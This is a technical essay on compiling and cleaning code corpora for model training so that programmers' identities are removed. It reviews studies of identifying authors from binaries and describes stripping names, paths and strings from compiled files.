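Insertion sort moves each item back until it reaches its place. Selection sort repeatedly searches the rest of the list for the smallest item. A compiler will remove the names, inline the `swap` function and simplify the loop counters in both, but they will still make different comparisons in a different order. On a list of 1,000 items that is already sorted, insertion sort makes 999 comparisons and selection sort makes 499,500. No pass in LLVM's overview replaces one sorting algorithm with another, so the machine code still reflects the programmer's choice of algorithm.

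### Choosing what to train on

Someone preparing a corpus has to decide how far to compile it. Grossman, Paehler and colleagues (2023), who built a large public data set of LLVM IR called *ComPile*, show how optimization changes a C function that adds two numbers. It reduces the function from eight instructions to two, and six of the original eight only set aside memory and move values in and out of it. The same function in Rust has two instructions even before optimization. Optimization therefore removes a difference between languages here, as well as differences between programmers.

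Grossman and colleagues collected their IR before LLVM's optimization passes so that users could run whichever passes they liked. A sensible approach is to store the unoptimized version and train on an optimized one. Optimization can add repetition to the training data, though, because inlining copies the same function into many places and some passes repeat the body of a loop several times.

For removing style, choosing O2 over O1 should matter more than choosing O3 over O2. In *On the Role of Pre-trained Embeddings in Binary Code Analysis*, Maier, Weißberg and Rieck (2025) compiled software from the Debian Linux distribution with two compilers at levels O0 to O3, producing about 1.3 million functions. About 70% of the functions compiled at O2 could equally have come from O3, and vice versa. O3 uses all of O2's settings and a few more, and many functions are too simple for the extra ones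 to change anything. O2 differs much more from O1.

IR is easier to learn from than assembly, but it also keeps more of the source. It records the type of each value and keeps loops in a form that is easy to analyse. *Accelerating Transfer-Learning-Based Autotuning with Predictive LLVM IR Performance Ranking* (2026) uses LLVM IR to predict how fast programs will run, partly because the IR still shows loop behaviour that a tool analysing short stretches of assembly would miss. Assembly drops most type information but adds details specific to one processor, such as its registers.

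Assembly also covers more languages, since many compilers don't use LLVM. If only the compiled file is available, a tool can sometimes convert it back to IR. *Binary Code Similarity Detection via Graph Contrastive Learning on Intermediate Representations* (2024) does this with RetDec, so that programs compiled for different processors share one form.

GCC has its own IR, called GIMPLE. *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation* (Valenzuela Ramirez, Gutierrez-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes it as closer to the source code than LLVM IR. GIMPLE also keeps small differences between languages, such as the different names for the true-or-false type in C and C++. LLVM IR is the better choice for removing such differences.

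The last decision is whether to use one compiler and processor or several. A single combination gives the most uniform corpus. Using several can help a model learn what a program does apart from how one processor does it, but it multiplies the data without adding new programs. *Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (Cummins, Seeker and colleagues, 2024) used one version of LLVM and mostly one type of processor. About 85% of its 401 billion tokens were for ordinary Intel and AMD chips, and most of the rest were for ARM chips. The corpus was split almost evenly between IR and assembly.

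If a developer uses several compilers, every program should go through all of them. Otherwise the compiler may be a clue to which project a program came from, and so to who wrote it.

### Code that does not compile

A formatter can process a single file, but a compiler usually needs the whole project, including the right version of every library it uses. Grossman and colleagues therefore drew mainly on package managers, which store instructions for building each piece of software. Their tools added a build option that made the compiler save its IR. They also collected a few large programs one at a time, including the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel.

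The public version of ComPile contains only code with permissive licences. As text, it takes up about 2.8 terabytes, or nearly 1.4 trillion tokens with the tokenizer from Meta's Llama 2. IR is very repetitive, so tokenizers made for it encoded the same text in only 88 to 195 billion tokens. The table uses the Llama 2 count.

| Language | Main source of packages | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
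| Rust | Rust's package repository | 736 |
| Julia | Julia's package registry | 548 |
| C++ | Spack, a package manager for scientific computing | 47 |
| Swift | Swift Package Index | 20 |
| C | Spack | 5 |

Rust and Julia make up about 95% of the total, far more than their share of the world's software. Their packages are easy to compile in bulk because both languages have central repositories and standard build tools, whereas C and C++ projects use many different build systems.

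Grossman and colleagues built the Swift packages on Linux, where closed-source Apple libraries such as SwiftUI aren't available. SwiftUI is used to make user interfaces, so the packages that failed to build probably included many that people interact with directly. The team left out Haskell because its packages need very specific versions of one another, and Fortran because each project needs its own compiler settings.

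Selecting popular packages that have passed a review will leave a corpus with less work by beginners than a random sample of public code. The corpus might then reveal less about how beginners program, but only because it contains fewer of their programs. If those programs also do different things from the selected packages, a model trained on the corpus will miss those skills too.

Working from loose source files creates a different bias, because files that compile without the rest of their project tend to be simple or self-contained. Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues started with C code from GitHub and dropped everything that didn't compile, which left about 310,000 samples. A partial remedy is to generate the missing definitions automatically. ExeBench's creators did this for some of the C functions in their collection, which Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues used for testing.

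Some languages don't compile ahead of time. Julia compiles a function only when a program calls it, and compiles a separate version for each combination of argument types. Grossman and colleagues therefore collected the versions that package authors had chosen to compile in advance, then ran the packages' tests to trigger more, which misses any code the tests don't call. Python and JavaScript programs normally run without producing a machine-code file, so a corpus of compiled code would leave out most of what people write in two of the most widely used languages. For these languages, standardizing the source code may be the only practical option.

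### Duplicated library code

Compiling projects separately produces many copies of the same libraries. If a thousand programs use the same library, its authors' habits may appear a thousand times in the corpus, while each program's own code appears once. Copies the compiler has inlined are especially hard to remove because they are mixed with the surrounding code.

Grossman and colleagues removed duplicates by computing a hash, a short fingerprint, for each compiled module, which usually corresponds to one source file. The hash includes the names of called functions but ignores other differences that don't affect meaning. It also ignores some details that do affect meaning, so that near-copies match. They report that this shrank the data by 35%, although their figures for the public version show a smaller drop, from 990 to 853 gigabytes. Julia's duplication rate was particularly high, at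 about 40% by their estimate, because they had saved each package together with the libraries it depends on.

Removing duplicate modules still leaves repeated functions in modules that otherwise differ. Someone concerned about style could remove duplicate functions too, but this would break up programs that a model might learn from as wholes.

### Traces of the toolchain and the source language

Compiled code contains traces of the compiler and settings that produced it. Maier and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a single function whether GCC or Clang had compiled it, with about 97% accuracy. It identified which of four optimization levels had been used only about 68% of the time, but so many functions compile to the same code at O2 and O3 that no classifier could do much better.

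A compiler's optimization level is easier to identify from a whole file. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Free Detection and Impact Analysis of Compiler Optimization Problems in Mobile Applications*, split compiled libraries into 2,048-byte pieces, classified each piece and combined the results. They identified the level correctly for 93.0% of libraries in a controlled data set and 81.9% in a set from real projects. On the real projects, they correctly distinguished low levels from high ones 90.8% of the time.

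These traces are harmless if one developer compiles the whole corpus the same way, because every file then has the same ones. They matter more in a corpus of ready-made binaries, where each file reflects the settings its maker chose. Hu and colleagues examined 21,972 libraries from popular Android apps and found that 30.5% used low optimization levels. A corpus of such files would contain a good deal of barely optimized code, which keeps more of the programmer's style. Compiling from source avoids this by letting the developer set the optimization level.

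The source language is harder to hide because each language has its own front end. In the function that adds two numbers, the optimized IR from C marks the addition with `nsw` ("no signed wrap"), which lets later passes assume that the result doesn't overflow. The IR from Rust has a plain addition. Machine code has no such mark, so compiling further removes the difference in this case.

Many other traces remain. Grossman and colleagues found far fewer functions shared between languages than repeated within a single language, and Julia shared almost none with the others. They suggest this is because languages have their own idioms, such as the small functions in C++ that only read or set a value, and encode function names differently. Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues add that C++ code calls its own support library while it runs. Removing names would eliminate only some of these differences.

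Some apparent traces of the source language may come from the compiler's version. In ComPile, Julia and Swift make heavy use of an instruction called `bitcast`, which reinterprets a value as another type, while C, C++ and Rust don't use it. But the data set mixes several versions of LLVM, and newer versions need far fewer of these instructions because they no longer record the type of data a pointer refers to. Using the same LLVM version for every language would remove this difference, though some languages' compilers lag behind the latest release.

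## Removing the text left inside compiled files

Optimization rewrites a program's instructions but leaves most of its text unchanged. If you compile the family bus fare function at O3, the words "Family total" are still in the file. The compiler and the linker, which joins compiled pieces into one program, also add names, folder paths and version numbers that the processor never uses. A developer can delete most of these additions without changing what the program does. String literals such as "Family total" are harder to remove because the program prints them, sends them or compares them with its input.

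### Where the text sits

Linux binaries use the ELF format, which divides a file into named sections. Linux man-pages' *elf(5)* describes these sections, and the table lists the relevant ones. The last column refers to GNU `strip` run with `--strip-all`.

| Section | Text it holds | Does `strip` delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| `.rodata` | String literals, such as "Family total" | No |
| `.data` | Text that the program can change as it runs | No |
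| `.symtab`, `.strtab` | Names of functions, global variables and source files | Yes |
| `.dynsym`, `.dynstr` | Names shared with other files, such as `printf`, and names of required libraries | No |
| `.debug` sections | Variable names, types, source paths, the compiler's name | Yes |
| `.comment` | The compiler's name and version | No |
| `.note.gnu.build-id` | A fingerprint of the file's contents | No |

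GCC and Clang put the source file's name in the symbol table even with debugging off, which is how authors' names got into the data in an experiment by Ali, Bilgis and colleagues, in *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*

Debug information lets a debugger match each instruction to a line of source code. In the examples in MaskRay's *DWARF in reproducible builds* (2022), it includes function and type names, the path of the source file, the folder where the compiler ran and the version of the tool that produced the file. The compiler often runs inside a user's home folder, whose path includes a login name. The `.dynstr` section can also hold a list of folders to search for libraries, some of which may exist only on the developer's machine.

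Windows programs use a different format, PE. Microsoft's specification defines separate sections for exported names, imported names and resources. Resources include icons, dialog boxes and a version record, which typically gives a company name and a copyright line. Each resource has a language code. Windows tools usually put debug information in a separate PDB file, but they write the path of that file into the program. The header has a timestamp, and Hexacorn's *Hunting for additional PE timestamps* identifies others in the debug section and the digital signature.

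LLVM IR can contain more names than a binary. Desaulniers's *kbuild* shows the IR for a Linux kernel function with and without value names (the names of parameters and local variables). The parameters named `%inp`, `%outp` and `%end_time` in the first version are `%1`, `%2` and `%4` in the second. Both versions keep the function's own name, `core_sys_select`, and the name of a data structure, `poll_wqueues`.

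An IR file also contains metadata, which is extra information attached to the code, and a `source_filename` line, which may hold a full path. Some of this ends up in the binary. LLVM's *file-source-filename.ll* tests that the file name reappears in the assembly, and its *ident-metadata.ll* tests that the compiler's version is written to `.comment`.

### The cleaning procedure

The first step is to build without debug data, using the option `-g0` in GCC or Clang. On Windows, turning off debug information in the linker also keeps the PDB path out of the program.

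The second step is to remap paths, which means telling the compiler to write a neutral folder name in place of the real one. This matters even without debug data, because the compiler replaces C's built-in word `__FILE__` with the path of the source file. The common `assert` check uses `__FILE__` to report where a program failed. According to Reproducible Builds' *Build path*, the option `-fdebug-prefix-map` changes paths only in debug data, while `-ffile-prefix-map` also covers `__FILE__`. Raj (2025) found another reason to prefer `-ffile-prefix-map`, since Clang still wrote full paths for some small functions inside C++ templates when given `-fdebug-prefix-map`.

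Some programs store the compiler options used to build them, and the remapping option contains the path it is meant to hide. A proposed fix for a package from CZ.NIC, the Czech domain registry, leaves remapping options out of the stored list.

The third step is to strip the binary. For a small program in a file named `fares.c`, the first three steps look like this:

```sh
SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=0 clang -O2 -g0 -ffile-prefix-map="$PWD"=. \
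    -Wl,--build-id=none fares.c -o fares
strip --strip-all --remove-section=.comment fares
```

The first command also fixes the date and leaves out the build fingerprint. A weaker option in GNU's *strip(1)*, `--strip-debug`, keeps the function names. Compiled files that haven't been linked yet need `--strip-unneeded`, which keeps the names the linker uses to connect them. For library archives, `-D` replaces user IDs and timestamps with zeros.

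The fourth step is to drop metadata, which matters most for a corpus of IR. LLVM has a pass that deletes debug information, value names, type names and the names of functions that only one file uses (*StripSymbols.cpp*). It keeps names that other files might need, so `familyTotal` would survive. A developer can avoid this by first joining the whole program into one IR file and marking everything except `main` as internal. The pass doesn't change `source_filename`, so a script has to set it to the same word in every file. A training corpus doesn't need the original filename, which LLVM uses to tell apart local functions in profile data, the record of how often each part of a program runs (Johnson, 2016, *Document source_filename in LangRef*).

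Another LLVM pass, in *MetaRenamer.cpp*, renames functions that other files use as well, except `main` and standard library functions. Programmers use it to disguise private code before sending it with a bug report. It is less suitable for a corpus. It picks new names from a list of 17 programmer in-jokes, including `wombat` and `spam`, using a number computed from the module's identifier, which is often its file name. It also handles one module at a time, so a function could have one name in the file that defines it and another in a file that calls it. Assigning numbered names across the whole program avoids these problems.

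On Windows, a developer who builds from source can leave out the file that lists the icons, dialogs and version details. A program that opens those dialogs will no longer run properly, but a model can still train on its code.

The fifth step is to replace the contents of string literals. If the developer has the source, this step should come before optimization. An optimizing compiler may copy a short string by putting its characters directly into an instruction, where a tool that cleans only `.rodata` would miss them. On an Intel chip, for example, the word "fare" can become the number `0x65726166`, which is its four letters in reverse order.

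### Help from reproducible builds

People who work on reproducible builds want anyone to be able to compile a program from its published source and get the same file, byte for byte, to check that nobody has tampered with the official version. Many of the options above came out of their work to track down the ways a developer's computer affects a binary.

Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* describes a setting that gives every tool the same date to use instead of the current time. On Windows, Microsoft (2018) describes replacing the header's timestamp with a hash of the finished file. PyPI's *Normalize PE files for reproducible MSVC++ builds* lists several fields that still vary between builds, including four more timestamps, and provides a small tool to reset them.

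Reproducible builds also suggest a test. A developer can build the same program twice, changing the user name, folder and date between builds, and compare the results. Any difference is a leak from the build environment.

A compiled file can be reproducible and still contain its author's name, as long as the name is the same in every build. The Linux kernel's *Reproducible builds* documentation explains how to override the user and computer names that a kernel build normally records. It suggests that people building from a Git commit could use the committer's address, which makes the build reproducible but puts someone's email address in it. A developer preparing a corpus should use a meaningless word instead.

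### What stripping leaves behind

Stripping leaves string literals in place, along with any names the program needs while it runs.

A program that uses a shared library finds the library's functions by name, so names such as `printf` have to stay. A shared library also has to keep the names of the functions it offers to other programs. A developer can rename those if they also update every program in the corpus that calls them. Static linking makes most of these names unnecessary by copying the library into the program. But it also copies the library's own text, including error messages such as "No such file or directory", and adds duplicate code to the corpus.

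Other names survive because of reflection, which lets a running program look up its own parts by name. Objective-C finds the code for each method call this way, so its binaries keep method names. Go keeps type names for reflection and function names so that a crashing program can report where it was. Many C++ programs contain the names of their classes. Stripping removes none of these names, because they are in sections the running program reads. A tool has to rename them before compilation, and this breaks any program that builds a name from pieces, such as `"get" + field`.

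### Replacing the contents of strings

The simplest treatment replaces every letter with an `x`, but that would damage even the bus fare program. In the string "Family total: %d", the `%d` tells `printf` where to put the number and how to write it. A careful tool keeps `%d` and replaces only the words around it. In LLVM IR, the string changes from the first line to the second:

```llvm
@.str = private constant [18 x i8] c"Family total: %d\0A\00"
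@.str = private constant [18 x i8] c"xxxxxxxxxxxxxx%d\0A\00"
```

The new string has the same length as the original, so nothing else in the program has to change. But the length is still a small trace of the original text, which is why Horlboge and colleagues padded strings in their obfuscation experiment.

Some of the text in a compiled file is there for other programs to read. A web client sends the word `GET` and looks for `Content-Length` in the reply. If a tool replaces those words, the client can no longer communicate with any web server, and a model trained on it would learn a protocol that doesn't exist. A developer can prevent this by keeping a list of words from published standards and leaving them unchanged. These words are still English, but they reveal little about the programmer, because everyone who writes a web client has to use them.

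It is harder to decide whether to remove error messages. Replacing them rarely affects a program's calculations, although another program may search the output for a particular phrase. But a message such as "age can't be negative" also explains the comparison just before it, and without the message the model has to infer the purpose of the check from the code alone. The model can also learn from the message that people have ages, which is the kind of information that a developer following Kumar and Garrabrant would want to remove. I expect removing strings to lose the most information in programs that mostly handle text, where the strings are a large part of the logic.

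Placeholders need to be consistent within each program. If two files contain the word "child" and the program compares the two copies, both need the same replacement. Using the same replacement across the whole corpus is riskier, because a model could learn what placeholder 17 means from thousands of examples, much as a classifier can match Stunnix's encoded strings. Restarting the numbering for each program avoids this. Even then, a program that searches for "fare" inside "fares.txt" will no longer find it unless the tool preserves that overlap.

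GNU's `strip` and the LLVM passes above don't change string contents, so a developer has to write a tool for this step. The step is much easier with source or IR than with an already compiled binary, where the tool must guess which bytes are text.

### Clues in malware

Malware investigators look for the text that this procedure removes. In *Definitive Dossier of Devilish Debug Details*, Miller (2019) found PDB paths in about 5% of the malware in a large collection held by the security company FireEye. Some contained a user name, such as `C:\Users\Yousef\Desktop`. Another included a folder named 桌面, which is Chinese for "desktop". Chinese versions of Windows XP gave the folder that name automatically, so the path revealed the computer's language setting even if the programmer never typed Chinese.

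Miller reports that FireEye confirmed the identities of individual attackers partly from these paths. In *PE files and debug info*, Stevens (2017) also used them to track malware developers. Even APT29, which Miller considers one of the better groups at staying quiet, left a few paths across thousands of files. Such paths still appear in malware. MalwareBazaar's *SUSP_PDB_Path_Keywords* lists a match in January 2026 for a rule about suspicious paths.

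These clues are easy to fake, so a name in a path can suggest who wrote the program but can't prove it. A linker option lets a programmer write any path into the file, and Miller suggests adding a folder named `Homework\CS1101` to make an attack look like a student's work. Miller also found malware whose path had been replaced with zeros, possibly because someone had wiped it. *Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries* (Gray, Sgandurra and Cavallaro, 2021) describes "false flags", where one group imitates another so that investigators blame the wrong people.

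For a training corpus, it doesn't matter whether the name in a PDB path is genuine, because a model can learn from a false one too. Berninger (2019) points out in *Definitive Dossier of Devilish Debug Details* that a PDB path isn't directly tied to what the program does, so removing the name doesn't make the model less capable.

### Checking the cleaned corpus

To check the result, extract the strings from the cleaned files, take a random sample and count how many contain natural language. On Linux, this command collects 1,000 strings of at least six characters:

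```sh
find corpus -type f -exec strings -a -n 6 {} + | shuf -n 1000 > sample.txt
```

A person or a language model can then label the sample. It helps to decide beforehand whether words like `Content-Length` count, and to label a sample from the untreated corpus for comparison. Some results will be accidents, such as `AWAVAUATUSH`, which is how the instructions at the start of many functions on Intel and AMD chips appear when read as text.

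The command looks for plain English characters, so it misses much of the text in Windows programs, which often use two bytes per character. Adding `-e l` finds that text, and `-e S` helps with other alphabets. Neither option finds words in pictures or compressed data. Gray and colleagues describe malware authors who "pack" a program, compressing it so that it unpacks itself when it runs. Packed files can look clean in this test because their text is unreadable until they run, so they should be unpacked first or left out.

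A corpus may contain natural language even if a sample of it has none. If a sample of 1,000 strings is clean, the share of strings in the corpus that contain natural language is probably below 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a corpus of 100 million strings, that could still mean almost 300,000.

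## Testing whether authors can be identified after compilation

Once a developer has removed the text from a compiled file, most of what remains is instructions, and these may still reflect the habits of whoever wrote the program. Researchers test this by training classifiers on compiled programs by known authors. The classifiers consistently do better than chance, but their accuracy varies between studies. With 100 candidate authors, one team reported 96% accuracy, and a second team that repeated the experiment got 63%.

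### The first experiments

Rosenblum, Zhu and Miller ran the earliest of these tests in *Who Wrote This Code?* (2011). They used Code Jam programs because everyone in the contest solves the same tasks, so a classifier can't succeed just by recognizing what a program does. They removed the library functions that the linker had copied into each file, then counted simple patterns in the rest, including runs of one to three instructions, runs of three or four bytes, and groups of three connected basic blocks. They kept the 1,900 patterns, out of several hundred thousand, that were most informative about the author. The short runs of instructions and bytes were more useful than the patterns in the program's structure.

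The classifier picked the right author 81% of the time from 10 candidates, 77% from 20 and 51% from 191. Guessing at random among 191 would be right about 0.5% of the time.

Accuracy was much lower on projects from a university course on operating systems, at 38% for 20 students. Each student wrote only four to seven programs, compared with eight to sixteen for each contestant. The professor also supplied part of the code and a strict specification for the rest. Professional programmers often work under similar constraints, so the course may be a better guide to ordinary software than the contest.

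Rosenblum and colleagues also tried to group programs by author without any labelled examples from those authors. They used a separate set of 30 programmers to learn which patterns differ between people, then gave those patterns more weight when grouping programs by 10 others. This weighting raised the score from 0.51 to 0.61, where 1 means perfect groups. AI models trained on code usually have no author labels either, so this experiment resembles their training more closely than the others do.

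### From machine code back to a syntax tree

Aylin Caliskan, who led the source-code study of 1,600 contestants, then looked for the same kinds of features in compiled programs. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* describes the method, which uses disassembly to translate machine code into assembly and decompilation to go further and produce source-like code.

Caliskan and colleagues compiled nine C++ programs by each of 100 Code Jam contestants, without optimization and with the symbol tables left in. They ran two disassemblers on every file. The simpler one, ndisasm, decodes a file from the first byte to the last, whether or not the bytes are instructions. The other, radare2, recognizes the parts of a file and extracts symbols and strings. They then used Hex-Rays, a commercial decompiler, to convert each program into C-like code, and parsed that code into a syntax tree. A 70-line program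 typically grew to about 900 lines when decompiled.

All this produced about 705,000 features. A random forest trained on the full set identified the right author only about 30% of the time, probably because each tree chooses from a few features at random and most features were zero for most programs. Keeping only the features most informative about the author left fewer than 2,000 and raised accuracy to 90%. Then dropping features that largely duplicated others left 53 and raised accuracy to 96%.

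In each round, the researchers trained the classifier on eight contest tasks and tested it on the ninth. Accuracy was 99% for 20 candidates and 83% for 600. With 100 candidates, training on just one program per author gave 65% accuracy, and training on three gave 91%.

They then repeated the test on programs they had optimized, obfuscated or stripped. Each row of the table is an adaptive test, because they trained the classifier on programs treated the same way as the test programs.

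| Treatment (100 authors) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Optimization at O1 | 93 |
| Optimization at O2 | 89 |
| Optimization at O3 | 89 |
| Obfuscation with Obfuscator-LLVM | 88 |
| Stripping, without optimization | 72 |

Stripping lowered accuracy by 24 points and optimization by only 7, although stripping doesn't change any instructions. Much of the evidence of authorship must therefore have come from the symbol table. The figures for stripped and optimized programs may be too low, because the team reused the 53 features it had chosen on unmodified programs. Some of those features no longer exist in a stripped file, and an analyst could choose better replacements.

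To find out how style gets through a compiler, Caliskan and colleagues compared 150 features of the original source with the same features in the decompiled code. The average similarity was only 0.35, where 1 means identical. But when they trained a model to predict the source features from the decompiled ones, the similarity between the predicted and original features was 0.81. They concluded that the information survives in a changed form. The 0.81 is weaker evidence than it looks, because contest programs resemble each other and a prediction of the average program might also score well. For individual features, the correlation between the predicted and true values averaged only 0.32.

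The team also compiled single-author projects from GitHub and identified the programmer out of 50 with 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 2%. But some of an author's files may come from the same project, and Caliskan and colleagues warn that the classifier might then recognize the project's subject instead of the author's style.

In practice, an analyst can't be sure that the real author is on the list of candidates. When the researchers tested the classifier on programs by 100 people whose code it had not been trained on, it still attributed each program to a candidate, though with lower confidence. Rejecting every answer below a confidence of about 0.72 gave the right outcome for 90% of a mixed set of programs by known and unknown authors.

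### A replication with lower scores

Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with the code that Caliskan's team had published. The original programs were unavailable for privacy reasons, so Ali's team drew new sets of authors from Code Jam. Their accuracy was 82% for 20 authors, 73% for 50 and 63% for 100, compared with 99% for 20 and 96% for 100 in the original experiment. Accuracy also varied widely between groups of the same size, from 70% to 89% across five sets of 20 authors.

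They then examined the ten features most important to the classifier for each of ten authors, five whom it had confidently identified and five whom it had misidentified. Of the 64 distinct features on these lists, 33 came from ndisasm, and 29 of those came from data that ndisasm had wrongly disassembled as code.

The researchers noticed the problem because some of the top features involved instructions that ordinary programs rarely use, such as `insb` and `outsd`. In a 32-bit program, the letter "l" has the same byte value as `insb`, and "o" has the same byte value as `outsd`. ndisasm had translated text into nonsense instructions, and the classifier had been recognizing that text.

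Six of the 29 features came from source file names in the symbol table. These names included each author's username, so the classifier could identify authors partly from their usernames. Other features came from function names, from text such as `0.out` that an author used repeatedly, and from bytes that record positions within the file.

Ali and colleagues reran the 20-author test but gave ndisasm only the part of each file that holds code. The table shows the effect at each optimization level. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

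| Optimization level | ndisasm reads the whole file (%) | ndisasm reads only code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| O0 | 82 | 68 |
| O1 | 81 | 57 |
| O2 | 79 | 54 |
| O3 | 80 | 54 |
| Os | 80 | 56 |

In the first column, optimization makes almost no difference to accuracy, as expected if the classifier relied on text, which an optimizer mostly leaves alone, rather than on instructions. With the text hidden from ndisasm, O2 lowers accuracy by 14 points.

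The results in the second column, including the 54% at O2, still reflect some help from text, because the binaries kept their symbol tables and the researchers didn't change the other tools. Radare2 could still extract names and strings, and Hex-Rays could still put function names into the decompiled code.

### Why the two studies disagree

The misread data makes both teams' results harder to trust, but it doesn't explain the gap between them. Usernames in the files would have raised the replication's scores, which were the lower of the two.

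Username fragments may not have mattered much in the original study. Caliskan and colleagues chose 53 features using one group of 100 programmers, then used the same features on 100 others and again got 96% accuracy. A piece of one contestant's username would be almost useless for recognizing anyone in the second group, so most of the 53 features must have been of other kinds.

Other data that ndisasm misread as instructions could still have helped identify authors. Of the 53 features, 35 came from ndisasm, and 24 of those were patterns spanning two lines of its output. In the replication, 29 of the 33 leading ndisasm features were also pairs of lines, and at least 25 of those must have come from data. If the original features were similar, nearly half of the 53 reflected something other than instructions. Unlike usernames, names of library functions and positions within the file would carry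 over to a new group of authors.

The two teams also chose features differently. Ali's team used only the first of the two selection steps, because the published code didn't include the second. In the original experiment, the second step raised accuracy from 90% to 96%, so leaving it out might account for a few points of the 33-point gap. The replication also kept 200 features, because keeping only 53 had worked poorly.

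The choice of contestants probably matters too, given the 19-point spread between groups of 20. The extra years of contest data do not explain the gap. Ali's team used programs from 2008 to 2020, while the original study stopped at 2014, but accuracy fell further when they tried the shorter period on a small sample. A large part of the gap remains unexplained. Until someone runs both versions on the same files, 63% seems a safer figure to plan with than 96%, though the higher figure might be achievable, which matters to a developer who wants to hide authors.

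### Programs with many authors

Most software has several authors, so Meng, Miller and Jun (2017), in *Identifying Multiple Authors in a Binary Program*, tried to identify who wrote each basic block. They first examined the histories of three large open-source projects: the Apache web server, the GCC compiler and Dyninst, a toolkit for analysing binaries. In these projects, 85% of basic blocks each had a single author, compared with only 50% of functions.

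The researchers compiled all the code at O2 and described it without symbol information. Their classifier named the right author, out of 284 candidates, for 65% of about 900,000 blocks. Always naming the most prolific author would be right for 9% of the blocks, which is a fairer baseline than the roughly 0.4% expected from random guessing. A method that named one author per binary would reach only 32%, even if it always picked the main author.

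The features that had worked for whole programs gave 26% accuracy. Describing a block's surroundings, such as how deeply it was nested in loops and how large the function around it was, produced the largest single gain and raised accuracy to 38%. All of the new features and a much longer list of patterns brought it to 58%. Assuming that neighbouring blocks probably have the same author added the last 7 points, for a total of 65%.

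These gains don't all come from personal style. In a large project, people tend to look after particular parts, so a classifier that recognizes the network code can often guess who wrote it. Meng and colleagues tested each binary after training on all the others, including those from the same project. GCC's compilers for different languages also share much of their code. If the data set contained several of them, the classifier may have trained on some of the same functions it was later tested on. The researchers describe no step to remove such copies.

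Meng and Miller, in *Binary Code Multi-Author Identification in Multi-Toolchain Scenarios*, extended this work to three compilers and five optimization levels, for 15 combinations. They replaced GCC with the version-control system Git in the dataset and had 700 candidate authors. Their earlier classifier's accuracy was typically 59% when they trained and tested it on the same combination, and 13% when the combinations differed.

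The low figure comes from what is in effect a static test, so it doesn't show that a training corpus would be protected. A neural network trained on all 15 combinations at once reached 68%, close to the 71% that Meng and Miller got by first identifying the compiler and then using a network made for it. The networks learned to tell the compilers apart without being trained to do so. Compiling a corpus with several compilers is therefore unlikely to hide authors from a model that trains on all of it.

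Optimization raised accuracy, the opposite of what Caliskan's team found. Accuracy was lowest on unoptimized code from GCC, at 44%, and highest on code from Intel's compiler at O3, at 70%. Meng and Miller found evidence that inlining helps. One reason may be that optimized blocks contain more information. A block of unoptimized code does little besides move values in and out of memory, which looks much the same whoever wrote it. Optimization removes those moves and can bring work from several functions into the same place. Inlining also copies commonly used functions into many places, so a classifier that recognizes one copy will recognize the others.

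A whole program doesn't gain information in this way, because the optimizer can only rearrange or discard what the programmer wrote. This may be why optimization made contest programs harder to attribute. But in a smaller study, which Meng and Miller summarize, Hendrikse found no clear effect in either direction. With 20 contestants, accuracy was 92% at O0, 93% at O2 and 94% at Os. So a higher optimization level doesn't reliably hide the author, even though it removes many differences a person would notice.

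### Two functions by strangers

A different kind of test measures whether a model can tell if the same person wrote two compiled functions, using only authors whose code was not in its training data. In 2024, researchers built a system for this using contrastive learning, which trains a model to place functions by the same author close together and functions by different authors far apart. They trained it on one collection of functions from real projects and tested it on another. Training on real projects worked 7% better than training on Code Jam programs.

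They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a random pair by the same author gets a higher similarity score than a random pair by different authors. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The system scored 0.86, even on highly optimized code.

An AUROC of 0.86 is a weaker result than 86% accuracy would be in the earlier tests. Suppose an analyst compares an anonymous function with one function by each of 100 candidates, including the real author. On average, about 14 of the 99 wrong candidates would score higher than the real author. The scores would narrow the list of candidates but would seldom identify the author. An analyst with many functions from the same person could do much better by combining the scores.

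Shared subject matter could explain part of the result. Two functions from a video player are likely to use the same data structures and call the same helper functions. If most pairs by one author come from a single project, and most pairs by two authors come from different projects, a model can score well by recognizing projects. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare functions by different people within one project, and functions by one person in unrelated projects. The result from Meng and colleagues is somewhat reassuring because it covers 284 authors in only three projects, so knowing the project isn't nearly enough to reach 65%. Knowing which part of the project a block came from might still help a great deal.

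Debug builds could also raise the score. If a binary contains debug information, a decompiler can restore the programmer's variable names and types, which gives the model much of the original text. The good result on highly optimized code doesn't rule this out, because a compiler can optimize a program and add debug information at the same time. The simplest check is to strip every file before extracting the functions and see how far the score falls.

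### Skilled programmers, students and organizations

Caliskan and colleagues, who judged skill by how far contestants got in Code Jam, found that skilled programmers are easier to identify than less skilled ones, even after compilation. This matches the earlier result for source code. They suggest that programmers develop their own style as they gain experience. However, they give no figures for the difference in compiled code, and program length could also explain it. Later rounds have harder problems, which take longer programs to solve, and a longer program gives a classifier more evidence.

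A contestant had to get through several rounds to have nine programs in the data, so the 100-author experiments mostly tested people who were good at this kind of programming. Given this finding, beginners would probably be harder to tell apart. The finding also means that an analyst might be able to estimate a programmer's skill from a binary without being able to name the programmer, although neither team tested this directly.

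People who work together can also leave a shared style. The students in the operating systems course had all started from the same code, so the course would probably be easy to recognize. *BinMLM* (2022) describes a classifier for programming-contest binaries that beat earlier methods by 5 to 19% and could also check which organization was behind a piece of malware. The malware result may be evidence of shared code more than shared style, because a group that reuses its own components would be recognizable even if its members had no common habits. Shared code and shared style are both traces of the group that matter when cleaning a corpus.

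### What raises and lowers the figures

Contest programs probably make authors look easier to identify than they are in ordinary software. Every Code Jam program has to read its input and print its answers in a set format, and the few lines that do this are a large part of a short program. Contestants often copy them from one entry to the next. Caliskan and colleagues list operations on files and streams among their most revealing features. In the replication, the C function `scanf`, which reads input, accounted for 4 of 16 leading features from radare2 and 2 of 7 from the decompiler. These classifiers therefore partly recognize how someone sets up a contest entry, and such setup code would be a very small part of a large program like a web browser.

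Accuracy also depends heavily on the number of candidates. In the replication, it fell from 82% with 20 candidates to 63% with 100, and a public code corpus may have millions of authors. But accuracy always falls as the list of candidates gets longer, even when the code contains just as much information about each person, so a fair comparison requires converting the results to bits of information. A later section explains how.

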